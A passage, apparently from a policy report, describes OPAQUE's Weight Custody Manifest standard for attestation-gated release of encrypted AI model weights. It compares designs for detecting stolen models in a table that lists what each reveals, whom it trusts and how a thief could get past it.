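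In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that lets developers control where their weights can run. For instance, a developer might want to put its model on a customer's own servers without letting the customer copy it. The standard addresses the theft of weights but not the search for whoever stole them.

The developer sends the weights encrypted and signs a list of conditions. As Pogorelec describes it, a key broker, much like the key service in NVIDIA's procedure, then releases the key that decrypts the weights only to a machine whose attestation meets those conditions. The developer can withdraw access later.

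OPAQUE reports that it ran this exchange on an H100 and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration proves less, because it is an ordinary Python program that uses made-up evidence, and all 91 of its tests can pass without checking any GPU signatures.

Like NVIDIA's procedure, the standard protects weights only while they remain encrypted, and a thief with an unencrypted copy doesn't need the broker's key. The standard could still make unencrypted copies rarer by keeping them off customers' disks. A broker's record of each key release might also serve as the permit that a register needs, although OPAQUE did not design it for that.

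### The designs compared

The table assumes that the thief holds a plain copy of the weights and that the provider is honest and enforces the check.

| Design | What the provider learns | Who must be trusted | Does it reveal a stolen model? | How a thief could get past it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved serving program | Which program is running | Chip makers and the reviewer | Only an unmodified copy, and only if the program reports the weights' hash | Load stolen weights into the approved program |
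| Chip maker's licence | That the image has a licence | The chip maker | No | Use a licensed program |
| Inspection before launch | Whether the program follows the agreed rules | Chip makers and the checker's authors | No, because it examines code | Supply the weights as data |
| Register of weights | Match or no match | Chip makers, the checker's authors and the register | Yes, often including modified copies | Steal an unlisted model, or disguise its fingerprint |
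| Escrow or built-in access | Nothing, but investigators can see the whole model | Chip makers, the courts and the key holders | Yes, once a court has reason to order a search | Avoid suspicion, or rent where the law does not apply |
| Weight Custody Manifest | Nothing about the weights | Chip makers and the developer's key broker | No | Use the plain copy, which needs no key |
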